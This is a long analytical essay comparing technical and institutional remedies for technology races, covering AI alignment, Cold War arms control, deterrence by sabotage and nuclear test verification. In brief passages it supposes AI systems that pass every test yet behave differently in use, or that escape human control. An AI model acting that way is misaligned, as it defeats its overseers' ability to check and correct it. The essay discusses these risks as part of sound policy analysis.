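AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a similar argument about AI in 2025. Much technical work in the field aims at alignment, which means making an AI system do what its operators intend. Casper argued that alignment is sufficient for safety only if the combined effects of many systems and people acting at once cause no catastrophe, and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He thought both conditions were highly uncertain. If powerful AI spreads, as earlier technologies have, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and a perfectly aligned system would still do what they intend.

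He compared this with nuclear technology, where engineers have more or less solved the equivalent problem. Reactors reliably produce electricity, and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. But the danger of nuclear war remains, for institutional reasons, so good control of a technology is not enough to make it safe. Control still matters, because the world would be even more dangerous if warheads sometimes went off by themselves.

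The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a property of a model. When a model writes a persuasive email, for example, its input may not show whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. The same text can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and what else is in the message, so some of the protection has to come from email filters, banks and the police. This argument is convincing for misuse, but less so for a system that pursues aims its operators never gave it, since that system would carry the danger into many different settings.

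The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger raise this question in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They use the car, Weinberg's best example, to show how engineers can miss part of a problem. Seat belts and crash-test dummies designed around the average man left women much more likely to die in a crash. Better engineering is part of the remedy, but someone first had to notice that the tests left out women.

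David Krueger, another AI researcher, connected the argument to the commons in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Preventing human extinction benefits everyone, so no single developer has enough reason to pay for it. Krueger imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer personally faces only a one-in-a-million risk. Like Hardin's herdsman, the developer would keep the whole gain and bear only a fraction of the expected harm, though the stakes are much larger.

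Krueger added that partial progress on alignment might increase the danger. Nobody wants to deploy a system that hardly ever does what it should. Once it becomes useful, people have a strong incentive to deploy it, even though it still makes mistakes that nobody understands. Human oversight is also a competitive disadvantage, because an organisation may need weeks to discuss a result that a machine could act on in milliseconds.

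### Necessary, but not sufficient

Technical researchers replied that Casper was attacking a view that few of them hold. Many people who work on alignment also worry publicly about races between developers, and some organisations known for technical research have moved into policy. They think alignment research is necessary to work out how to build very capable AI safely, but not sufficient, because somebody must also make sure that everyone builds it that way. One researcher compared this to high-containment laboratories for dangerous viruses, arguing that they were worth inventing even though some scientists still do risky work under weaker precautions. Making such laboratories cheaper and easier to use also helps the people who campaign for stricter rules.

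Casper agreed that alignment techniques should exist, but he thought leading companies gave them too much attention. He also thought existing techniques were more likely than not already good enough. The researchers who replied strongly disagreed because they expect future systems to be much harder to align.

Let *a* be the chance that developers can control a powerful AI system, and *u* the chance that, if they can, people will use it without causing a catastrophe. The chance of a good outcome is *a* × *u*, which is zero if either number is zero. Someone who puts *a* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.5 gets 0.45. Adding 0.1 to *u* raises this to 0.54, while adding 0.1 to *a* raises it only to 0.50, so improving institutions seems more useful. Someone who swaps the two estimates would reach the opposite conclusion.

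On these assumptions the two kinds of work help each other, though they may still compete for money and talented people. They could conflict more directly if better alignment made careless use more likely, as Casper and Krueger feared. If *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 but *u* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of a good outcome would drop slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. Both men gave plausible reasons to expect some such effect but did not estimate its size. A large effect would be a reason to build institutions first, but the researchers' reply would still hold if the effect were small.

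The claim that *only* institutions can solve these problems is too strong. Wiesner and York needed inspectors with instruments, and a law requiring developers to use safe methods is of little use if nobody has invented any. Their narrower point is more defensible: a device will not end a contest if the other side can easily get around it, or if each side gains by refusing to adopt it. In those cases somebody has to change the rules or the rewards. But Crowe's objection still applies, because the need for an agreement does not give powerful rivals a reason to make one or keep it.

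## The case that neither restrains rivals and only power does

The strategist Colin Gray turned Crowe's doubt about powerful rivals into a general rule, which he called the arms control paradox in *House of Cards* (1992). Hostile states have the greatest need to limit their weapons, but their hostility stops them from agreeing to limits that matter. Friendly states can agree easily but have little reason to. In Gray's words, arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) gives the example of Britain and France. Both have nuclear weapons that could reach American cities, yet the United States neither wants nor needs a treaty limiting them.

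Gray thought that weapons were mainly a symptom of political conflict. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in the posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026), he traced the Soviet-American rivalry to geopolitics and ideology. Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles, and inertia and bureaucratic politics largely drove their programmes. They responded to the overall size of the American military effort and adapted their forces tactically to particular American weapons, but they rarely answered a major American programme with one of their own. If Gray was right, an American president who cancelled a missile had little reason to expect the Soviet Union to cancel one too.

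On this view, major rivals are usually in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a treaty helps only if someone can punish violations severely. Gray's followers think this requires strong military forces and a willingness to use them.

### Five fallacies

Michaela Dodge has recently extended Gray's argument. Her study, Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that Gray and Payne helped to found and where Trachtenberg also works. She argues that five mistaken beliefs have misled American negotiators for a century:

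1. Trade and economic liberalisation will make rivals peaceful.
2. Negotiating over arms will improve political relations by itself.
3. American weapons cause other states' build-ups, and American restraint will stop them.
4. Rivals share American assumptions about what is rational.
5. Other states will keep their agreements, or the United States can pressure them into doing so.

Her earliest case is the naval rivalry before the First World War, when Britain hoped that Germany would agree to build battleships more slowly. Admiral Tirpitz had argued in 1900 that Germany needed a fleet so strong that even an enemy who defeated it would be too weak afterward to keep its place in the world. According to a history that Dodge quotes, Germany kept the talks going largely to get through a "danger zone", the years before its fleet could deter a British attack.

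After that war, Germany broke the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements on long-range missiles in 1972, but according to Dodge, its strategic nuclear weapons increased about fourfold by 1985. It also secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia later suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

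Dodge concludes that hostile states ignore limits once they become inconvenient, while democracies keep to the letter of a treaty and often its "spirit". Elected leaders who have staked their reputations on an agreement are also slow to admit that the other side is cheating. She wants a "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind every American negotiation, and she wants Congress to make the government state in advance how it would respond to violations. Without such changes, she thinks the United States would be safer with no arms control.

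She writes that Germany built more warships than the Washington naval agreements allowed, but Germany never signed those agreements. Her error doesn't show that the interwar treaties worked, since Germany did break the limits that applied to it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty fits her claim about inconvenience better. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, describes its history in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington. By 2005 Russian ministers were complaining that China, Pakistan and others were building missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. In 2007 Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart that he wanted such missiles in Russia's south and east. Russia apparently decided to develop the banned missiles around 2008. American officials spent more than five years trying to bring it back into compliance, and in 2019 the United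 States withdrew.

Even so, the treaty had been in force for 31 years, and the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The pressure on Russia came partly from countries that the treaty didn't cover, so Gray's paradox, which is about hostility between the two signatories, explains only part of this failure. The United States and Russia tried to extend the treaty to other countries, but none would sign.

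### No trust and no way to check

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar argument about AI in September 2026, when some American technology leaders were calling for a slowdown. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he said on Fox News that China had already refused to slow down the most advanced AI. He argued that even if China promised to do so, the United States could not check that it had kept its promise, whereas it could check on the Soviet Union during their nuclear rivalry. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. Slowing down anyway, he argued, would "hand the whole ball game to China".

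The Cold War comparison supports Sacks less than he suggests. The two sides didn't trust each other then either, and for years they couldn't verify much because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. Satellites made verification possible without inspectors, and the agreements of the 1970s relied on them. Sacks may be right that nothing comparable exists for AI, but that is partly an engineering problem rather than a permanent fact about China.

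China's refusal is also less clear-cut than Sacks made it sound. The Associated Press report quotes a former Chinese ambassador to Washington who said there was a growing need for cooperation on AI. It also quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media, which said that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its own companies had to follow safety rules. These statements commit China to nothing, so they are weak evidence of what it would accept. But they are consistent with each side waiting for the other to go first, which can happen in a Stag Hunt as well as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

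### Deterrence by sabotage

If trust and treaties are unavailable, a state might still restrain its rival with a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to gain dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not advocating attacks.

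Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model, and could escalate to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Let *V* be what a state would gain from a successful bid for dominance, *C* what it would lose if a rival wrecked the project, and *m* the chance that the rival does so in time. If not trying is worth 0, the threat deters when

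(1 − *m*)*V* − *mC* ≤ 0, which means *m* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *C*).

Suppose a successful project has a payoff of 10 and a wrecked one has a payoff of −2. Then *m* must be at least 10/12, or about 83%, to deter the bid. A rival with a 90% chance of discovering the project in time, and a 90% chance of stopping it once discovered, succeeds 81% of the time, so the bid is still just worth making. If the chance of discovery falls to 50%, even sabotage that always works won't deter it.

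A harsher response lowers the required probability. If the loss is 10 instead of 2, for instance because the rival bombs the data centres, *m* needs to be only 50%. But the state has to believe that its rival would risk a war to do this. It must also expect to be left alone if it holds back. If there is a 20% chance that the rival will bomb it by mistake anyway, holding back is worth −2, and the required *m* rises to 60%. Good monitoring therefore helps both by detecting bids and by making a mistaken attack less likely.

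The two governments would also need a shared idea of what counts as a bid for dominance. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a large data centre could be training a dangerous system or running a shopping website. Without some understanding of which projects are off limits, a state might accidentally provoke an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such threats have an advantage, because they slow both sides down, while a race speeds both up. It also warns that the arrangement could become unstable if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

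*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as its historical examples Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a rival's programme. They are much weaker evidence that two powerful states could restrain each other by threatening sabotage, since none was a stand-off between equals. North Korea also built its bomb despite the sabotage.

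Sacks's argument is also a problem for this proposal, because a government that cannot tell whether China is keeping a promise will find it hard to tell when to carry out a threat. The tasks differ, since a saboteur can act on stolen secrets that it could never show to anyone else and may need to find only the largest projects, but much of the same evidence would help with both.

Nuclear deterrence also depended on technology and on understandings between rivals. Each side used early-warning systems to detect an attack. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline so their leaders could communicate quickly, and they came to tolerate each other's spy satellites. Supporters of Gray can reply that a state can launch a satellite without its rival's consent, and that rivals respect an unwritten rule because breaking it is dangerous. This is a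 fair defence of the importance of power, but those who make it concede that power restrains a rival more safely when both sides can see what is happening and know where the limits are.

### Bargains between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972, President Nixon signed the SALT agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. According to Edelman, Nixon wanted to limit the arms competition largely because the Vietnam War was draining money and attention. The two governments remained enemies, but each had a reason to make a deal.

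Gray's supporters can call the test ban unimportant, because both sides kept testing underground and their arsenals kept growing. But they treat the missile-defence treaty as harmful. Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet Union wanted the treaty in order to hold back American technology in a field where the Soviets were behind, and that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came afterwards. If the treaty did that much damage, then two hostile states had made an agreement with important effects.

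The timing doesn't prove that the treaty caused the build-up, either. If Soviet programmes were driven by inertia and five-year plans, as Gray himself argued, work on many of those missiles had probably begun before anyone signed. Dodge has a similar problem. She writes that adversaries arm with minimal regard for what the United States does, yet she also thinks that President Reagan's 1986 decision to abandon the SALT limits got Soviet attention and apparently helped to produce the next treaties. She could answer that rivals respond to strength but not to a good example. That may be true, but she also says that the change in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev made the 1987 missile treaty possible.

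These cases are consistent with a narrower version of the paradox, that hostile states will not agree to give up weapons they consider essential to their main political aims. Few serious defenders of arms control claim otherwise. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped found the field in 1961, accepted that weapons reflect conflicts between states, but added that weapons also affect those conflicts by making each side more or less afraid and more or less tempted to strike first. Enemies can therefore share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants.

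Modest agreements may serve that interest. Sibylle Bauer notes that arms control also includes information exchanges and other confidence-building measures, and argues that it remains useful partly because its role has widened. Trachtenberg also favours keeping lines of communication open, but warns that more dialogue may simply reveal how incompatible the two sides' aims are.

Agreements between friendly states can also matter later, because relations can sour faster than a country can rebuild its arsenal. In 2002, when relations were still fairly good, the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Those cuts left fewer warheads in place when the two countries fell out again. Dodge draws the opposite lesson from the 1990s. She argues that the United States gave up most of its short-range nuclear weapons, that Russia did not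 make the matching cuts it had promised, and that the Americans then found their lost capabilities very hard to restore. Her example is a much better argument for insisting on checking cuts made in friendly times than for avoiding them.

### What a list of failures can prove

The jacket text of *House of Cards*, as reproduced on the catalogue site LibraryCat, says that arms control has never worked because it never can. A list of failures cannot establish that, even as a pattern, without the total number of agreements. Ten failures would be 83% of twelve agreements but only 20% of fifty. Dodge's introduction describes her sources, which include congressional hearings, diplomatic histories and interviews, but gives no rule for choosing her cases. Failures also attract more attention than agreements like the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which has quietly kept military bases off the continent.

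Gray's supporters have two good answers. First, a high success rate might prove little, because governments often sign limits they already intended to observe. Antarctica is an easy case, since neither superpower badly wanted bases there. Second, one aggressor who rearms behind a treaty, as Germany did in the 1930s, can do more harm than dozens of successful agreements prevent. To test the paradox properly, a researcher would have to select hostile pairs of states before knowing how their agreements turned out, and then compare how they armed with and without limits.

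## The case that the nature of the problem decides

Gray judged an agreement's prospects by how hostile the two sides were. Other writers argue instead that certain features of the problem and the technology predict which remedy will work, and that neither devices nor institutions are better in general. *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, for example, argues against condemning technological fixes in advance, as critics do when they assume that a device can bring only temporary relief. A prediction about which remedy will work is useful only if someone can make it before a government pays for the research or opens the talks.

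### Vaccines and reading lessons

In December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, published three rules for technological fixes in the journal *Nature*. They wanted to help governments see where research would quickly reduce a social problem. As ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them, the rules are:

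- Cause and effect: the technology must itself contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
- Clear measures: people must be able to judge the results by criteria that hardly anyone disputes.
- A technical core: research must improve a standard technique that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three. A vaccine prepares the immune system for a germ in much the same way whether the clinic is well or badly run. Sarewitz and Nelson noted that American vaccination succeeds despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Doctors, parents, insurers and school districts can coordinate because they can all see whether children still catch the disease. Researchers have also had a working vaccine to improve on for more than two centuries. Country people already believed that cowpox protected against smallpox when Edward Jenner tested the idea in 1796, so that first vaccine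 did not come from basic science.

Teaching children to read has no equivalent of the vaccine. A method works only through a teacher, and teachers vary in skill. Children and schools vary too. Sarewitz and Nelson found that no method had stayed dominant for long, and saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. Education researchers also disagree about what their results mean. *Think Twice*, which applies the rules to online teaching during the pandemic, describes a 2020 survey in which European students preferred to be taught in person. Some took such results as evidence that students need personal contact, while others blamed the poor quality of the online courses.

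This account of reading is somewhat too bleak. In 2000 an American government panel reviewed the experiments and concluded that systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds, helps children learn to read. But schools argued about phonics for decades, and a school that adopts it still has to train its teachers, roughly as Sarewitz and Nelson would expect.

Vaccination also depends more on institutions than their contrast suggests. If one person with measles would infect about 15 others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out only when at least 1 − 1/15, or 93%, of people are immune. Two doses protect about 97% of those who get them, so about 96% of people need both. Many countries have used free clinics and school entry rules even to get close to that figure. *Knowledge Accumulation and the Development of Poliomyelitis Vaccines* argues that institutions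 also influenced whether polio researchers could build on one another's results. Sarewitz claimed only that technologies meeting the rules are better able to overcome political and organisational obstacles, which is easier to defend than the claim that they need no organisation.

The rules also don't give one answer for all vaccines. Yaqub (2015) argued that an HIV vaccine has been much harder to develop than many others in large part because researchers could not learn enough directly from people and had no good animal model of the disease. Researchers can check for both problems before they start, so these are the kind of features a forecast needs.

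### A forecast about the climate

Sarewitz and Nelson made at least one forecast that later events can test. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that they applied their rules to climate change and concluded that research should focus on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. These machines are appealing because they work wherever they stand, anyone can count the tonnes they remove, and nobody has to change how they live.

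So far this looks like a poor choice. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) puts carbon dioxide removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, mostly from planting forests and very little from machines. The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Governments spent far more on solar power than on air capture, so the comparison is not a fair test of what research could have achieved. But solar power arguably met the rules as well, since engineers had a standard silicon cell to improve and everyone could measure the cost of the electricity, so two careful people could have used the rules in 2008 to back different technologies.

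The rules also omit side effects and public resistance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that carbon removal has met opposition from both ends of American politics. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recommends that developers study unwanted effects and consult the people who will live with a device well before they finish designing it. Doing so would make a forecast more realistic but less simple.

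### Turning the rules into a score

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, tried to make the rules more systematic. They pointed out that an effort can fail despite meeting the rules or succeed without meeting them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a guiding theory or a standard technique to improve. The paper therefore treated the rules as a way to screen options before choosing several to pursue at once.

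In their method, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. A function *g* converts each score *p* into a level of confidence, and the total is

*F* = [*g*(*p*₁) × *g*(*p*₂) × *g*(*p*₃)]^(1/3).

A cautious decision-maker uses *g*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which stays low until the evidence is fairly good. Someone desperate for a solution uses *g*(*p*) = (1 − *e*^−*p*)/(1 − *e*^−1), which rises quickly at first. Because the formula multiplies the three values, a zero on any rule makes the total zero. If it averaged them, a device that does nothing about the problem could still get a positive total for its superb technical core.

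Almudi and colleagues used 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, with a pass mark of 0.5. Some of their results were:

| Technology | Cause and effect | Technical core | Clear measures | Cautious total | Eager total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dyes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic dyes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Batteries for large-scale storage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
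| Pumped hydropower | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The result for dyes is correct but proves little, since it is well known that synthetic dyes replaced natural ones in the late nineteenth century. The scores are also less precise than they look, since natural dyes score "low" on clear measures in the paper's text but "medium" in its table.

Energy storage was a better test, because nobody knew the outcome. The formula ranked batteries first among five options, which was a good choice. But the scores behind the ranking rested on a judgement that batteries big enough for large-scale storage were "physically unfeasible", and by the end of 2024 California alone had more than 10 gigawatts of battery storage. The paper's question was whether batteries could do the whole job alone, which they still don't. Even so, a formula cannot correct for experts' misjudgements about what engineers will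 manage to build.

### Which weapons can a treaty limit?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for similar signs in arms control. They note that states have managed to limit many weapons, even though almost every weapon has a related civilian technology. They argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two features of the technology.

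One is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where states deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and commercial products. Wide use therefore sharpens the transparency-security trade-off, which Vaynman had studied earlier with Andrew Coe. The combinations are:

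| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections could expose secrets, but rivals can often check from outside: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | States need close inspections but can usually tolerate them: nuclear fuel production | States need close inspections and cannot tolerate them: cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom right the "dead zone" and predict that agreements there will almost always fail.

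To test this, they studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology after 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Sixteen cases involved widely used technology whose military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart. States made many agreements in these cases but kept the checks limited. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections at all. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but restricted where and when they could happen.

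### Missiles and satellites

The best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on the number of long-range missiles each had. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries signed the first SALT agreement.

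Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s American officials thought they could recognise a Soviet satellite that carried a bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons in orbit without provisions for checking compliance. In the 1970s spacecraft became able to approach and dock with others, so a craft built to repair satellites could wreck them as well. Armies and businesses also came to rely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

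These cases are a problem for Gray's argument. The two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. They were equally hostile in both negotiations, so hostility alone cannot explain why only one produced a treaty.

Other things varied, however. By the 1970s the two sides had roughly equal missile forces, and better satellites made those forces easier to see. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the visible difference between the rockets had a separate effect, but satellites had to photograph that difference first. In the 1980s, President Reagan also wanted to develop missile defences that might use weapons in space. When his officials said a ban was impossible to verify, they may have been giving the most convenient of several reasons.

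The overall pattern is only suggestive. States reached no agreement in four of the five dead-zone cases, but they also reached none in three of the six cases where the technology had few uses and its military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart. With so few cases, one or two different ratings would change the pattern. Vaynman and Volpe also rated the technologies themselves, knowing which talks had failed. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their argument because it works badly, and the failed missile freeze because they had expected only "modest" prospects. It is hard to say which result in either category would have counted against them.

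### Changing the technology on purpose

Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart without anyone intending it, and engineers might be able to create such differences deliberately. SALT II required a visible difference on some aircraft, so the US Air Force added curved fairings to the wings of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could pick them out. States can therefore sometimes negotiate a technology's category instead of having to accept it as fixed.

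Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed this for AI. The introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes their plan for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

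A bomber is large and hard to hide, but software is easy to copy without its watermark. A state that openly marks a hundred military systems could still have unmarked ones. Separate hardware would be more convincing, because chips are physical objects that someone can count.

Engineers could also try to make inspections reveal less. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a proposed chip with a secure processor that checks computations against agreed rules and blocks forbidden ones, while keeping the owner's data confidential. The dead zone arises because inspecting a widely used technology exposes secrets, and the chip, if it worked, would reduce that exposure. But each side would need to trust that the other had not tampered with the design.

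### What the theories predict for frontier AI

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules give a mixed forecast for frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. Alignment fits their rule on cause and effect well, since the control would be part of the system itself. It fits the rule on clear measures less well, because a system might pass every test and still behave differently in use. Researchers also disagree on a technical core, as the dispute between Casper and his critics shows. By these rules, a government should fund the research but not count on quick success.

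The cause-and-effect rule is the hardest to apply to mistrust between states. Suppose experts scored attestation by chips at 0.8 for its technical core, 0.8 for clear measures and only 0.2 for cause and effect. The technical score is high because engineers already have digital signatures and secure processors, and the causal score is low because an accurate record doesn't make a rival want to hold back. Almudi and colleagues' cautious total would then be 0.44 and their eager total 0.60. The low causal score seems right in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, where doubt about the rival is the main obstacle, 0.8 would be more reasonable, and both totals would rise to almost 0.9. Choosing between these scores takes a judgement about politics, which the rules don't provide.

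Work on checking compliance with AI agreements is also at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that humanity is not yet capable of safe AI arms control, and proposes directions for research. Sarewitz would describe such research as exploration, which is likely to succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing.

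Vaynman and Volpe were more definite in 2023. They placed AI in the dead zone and expected attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". The features that distinguish a military system may be hidden in its code, and a state that reveals the code could expose other weapons and commercial products. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts their argument and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further, calling civilian and military AI "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent.

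But inspectors can count some of those inputs. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post, compares advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, as a single scarce resource that others could track. Vaynman and Volpe did not test this idea because their study left out components such as microprocessors, though they thought most of the technologies they excluded would also have been widely used and hard to tell apart. For nuclear weapons, they rated the narrow activity of producing bomb fuel, not energy technology as a whole. Someone who rated "training runs above a certain size" instead of "AI" might likewise find a handful of sites where close inspection was tolerable. But large data centres usually do many kinds of work, and according to War on the Rocks, a security policy website, checking is hardest where permitted and prohibited work share a facility.

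The kind of limit also matters, because inspectors need to tell military from civilian use only if a treaty forbids one and allows the other. If states feared the systems themselves, they could limit all training above some size, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-destroying chemicals in civilian products. This would remove one of the two obstacles in the dead zone, but it would not protect the secrets of the companies and armed forces involved. States would also have to give up some civilian benefits, which they would accept only if they took the danger very seriously.

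Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting what states do with AI, rather than what they build or own. Rivals could then watch for the effects of forbidden actions without inspecting anyone's code. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage is done. Governments might tolerate that delay for a cyberattack on a power station, but a late response would be little use against an AI system that nobody could bring back under control.

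## Is missing information what blocks agreement?

Governments that reject a treaty often say they would be unable to tell whether the other side was complying. If that is the real obstacle, better instruments should lead to agreement. The nuclear test ban is a good case for checking this because governments have argued about it since the 1950s. Methods of detecting tests improved over most of that time, while relations between the nuclear powers improved and worsened independently.

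### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Nuclear tests in the air or under water are fairly easy to detect, because they scatter radioactive debris or send sound a long way through the ocean. Underground tests are harder to identify, because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and thousands of small earthquakes happen every year.

Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by how the ground moves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing much stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion. Depth helps too, since many earthquakes start more than ten kilometres down, far deeper than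 anyone has placed a bomb. But seismologists can't tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size by seismic waves alone. Direct proof comes from radioactive gases, above all xenon, but sometimes none leak out of the ground.

A tester can also muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. The blast crushes and melts the surrounding rock in a tight hole and sends out strong waves, but in a big enough cavity the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the rock only flexes and springs back. Fully muffling one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) takes a cavity roughly 50 metres across and perhaps a kilometre down, and the volume needed grows in proportion to the explosion's energy. In 1966 the United States fired a 380-ton device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal looked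 like that of an explosion about 70 times smaller. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives 70-fold as the largest reduction on record and cites a National Academies estimate of only 20- to 40-fold for harder rock.

### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify compliance with a nuclear test ban. They were to leave politics aside. By August they had agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought the network could recognise as natural about 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test. Inspectors could visit the sites of the rest.

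The seismic estimates relied heavily on a single underground explosion that the United States had set off in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the Americans tested several more, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. American scientists now thought an explosion would have to be about 20 kilotons for the same network to give the same confidence. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity might cut the signal by a factor of 300, about four times the largest reduction anyone has since achieved. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a reason to avoid an agreement. Better science therefore made agreement harder for a while, because it showed both sides how little evidence there had been for the first estimate.

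The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections. The Americans had asked for about 20 a year in 1960. By early 1963 they wanted seven, and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. As War on the Rocks points out, neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and there was also the risk that inspectors would spy.

Instruments alone could not settle how many inspections would be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose that seismometers record 70 doubtful tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise a test when they reach one. Three visits have about a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have about a 42% chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a threat deters when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than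 1. With a penalty of 4, seven inspections would deter cheating but three would not. With a penalty of 6, three would be enough. Better seismology could shorten the list of 70, but Kennedy could not learn from it what penalty a Soviet government caught cheating would suffer.

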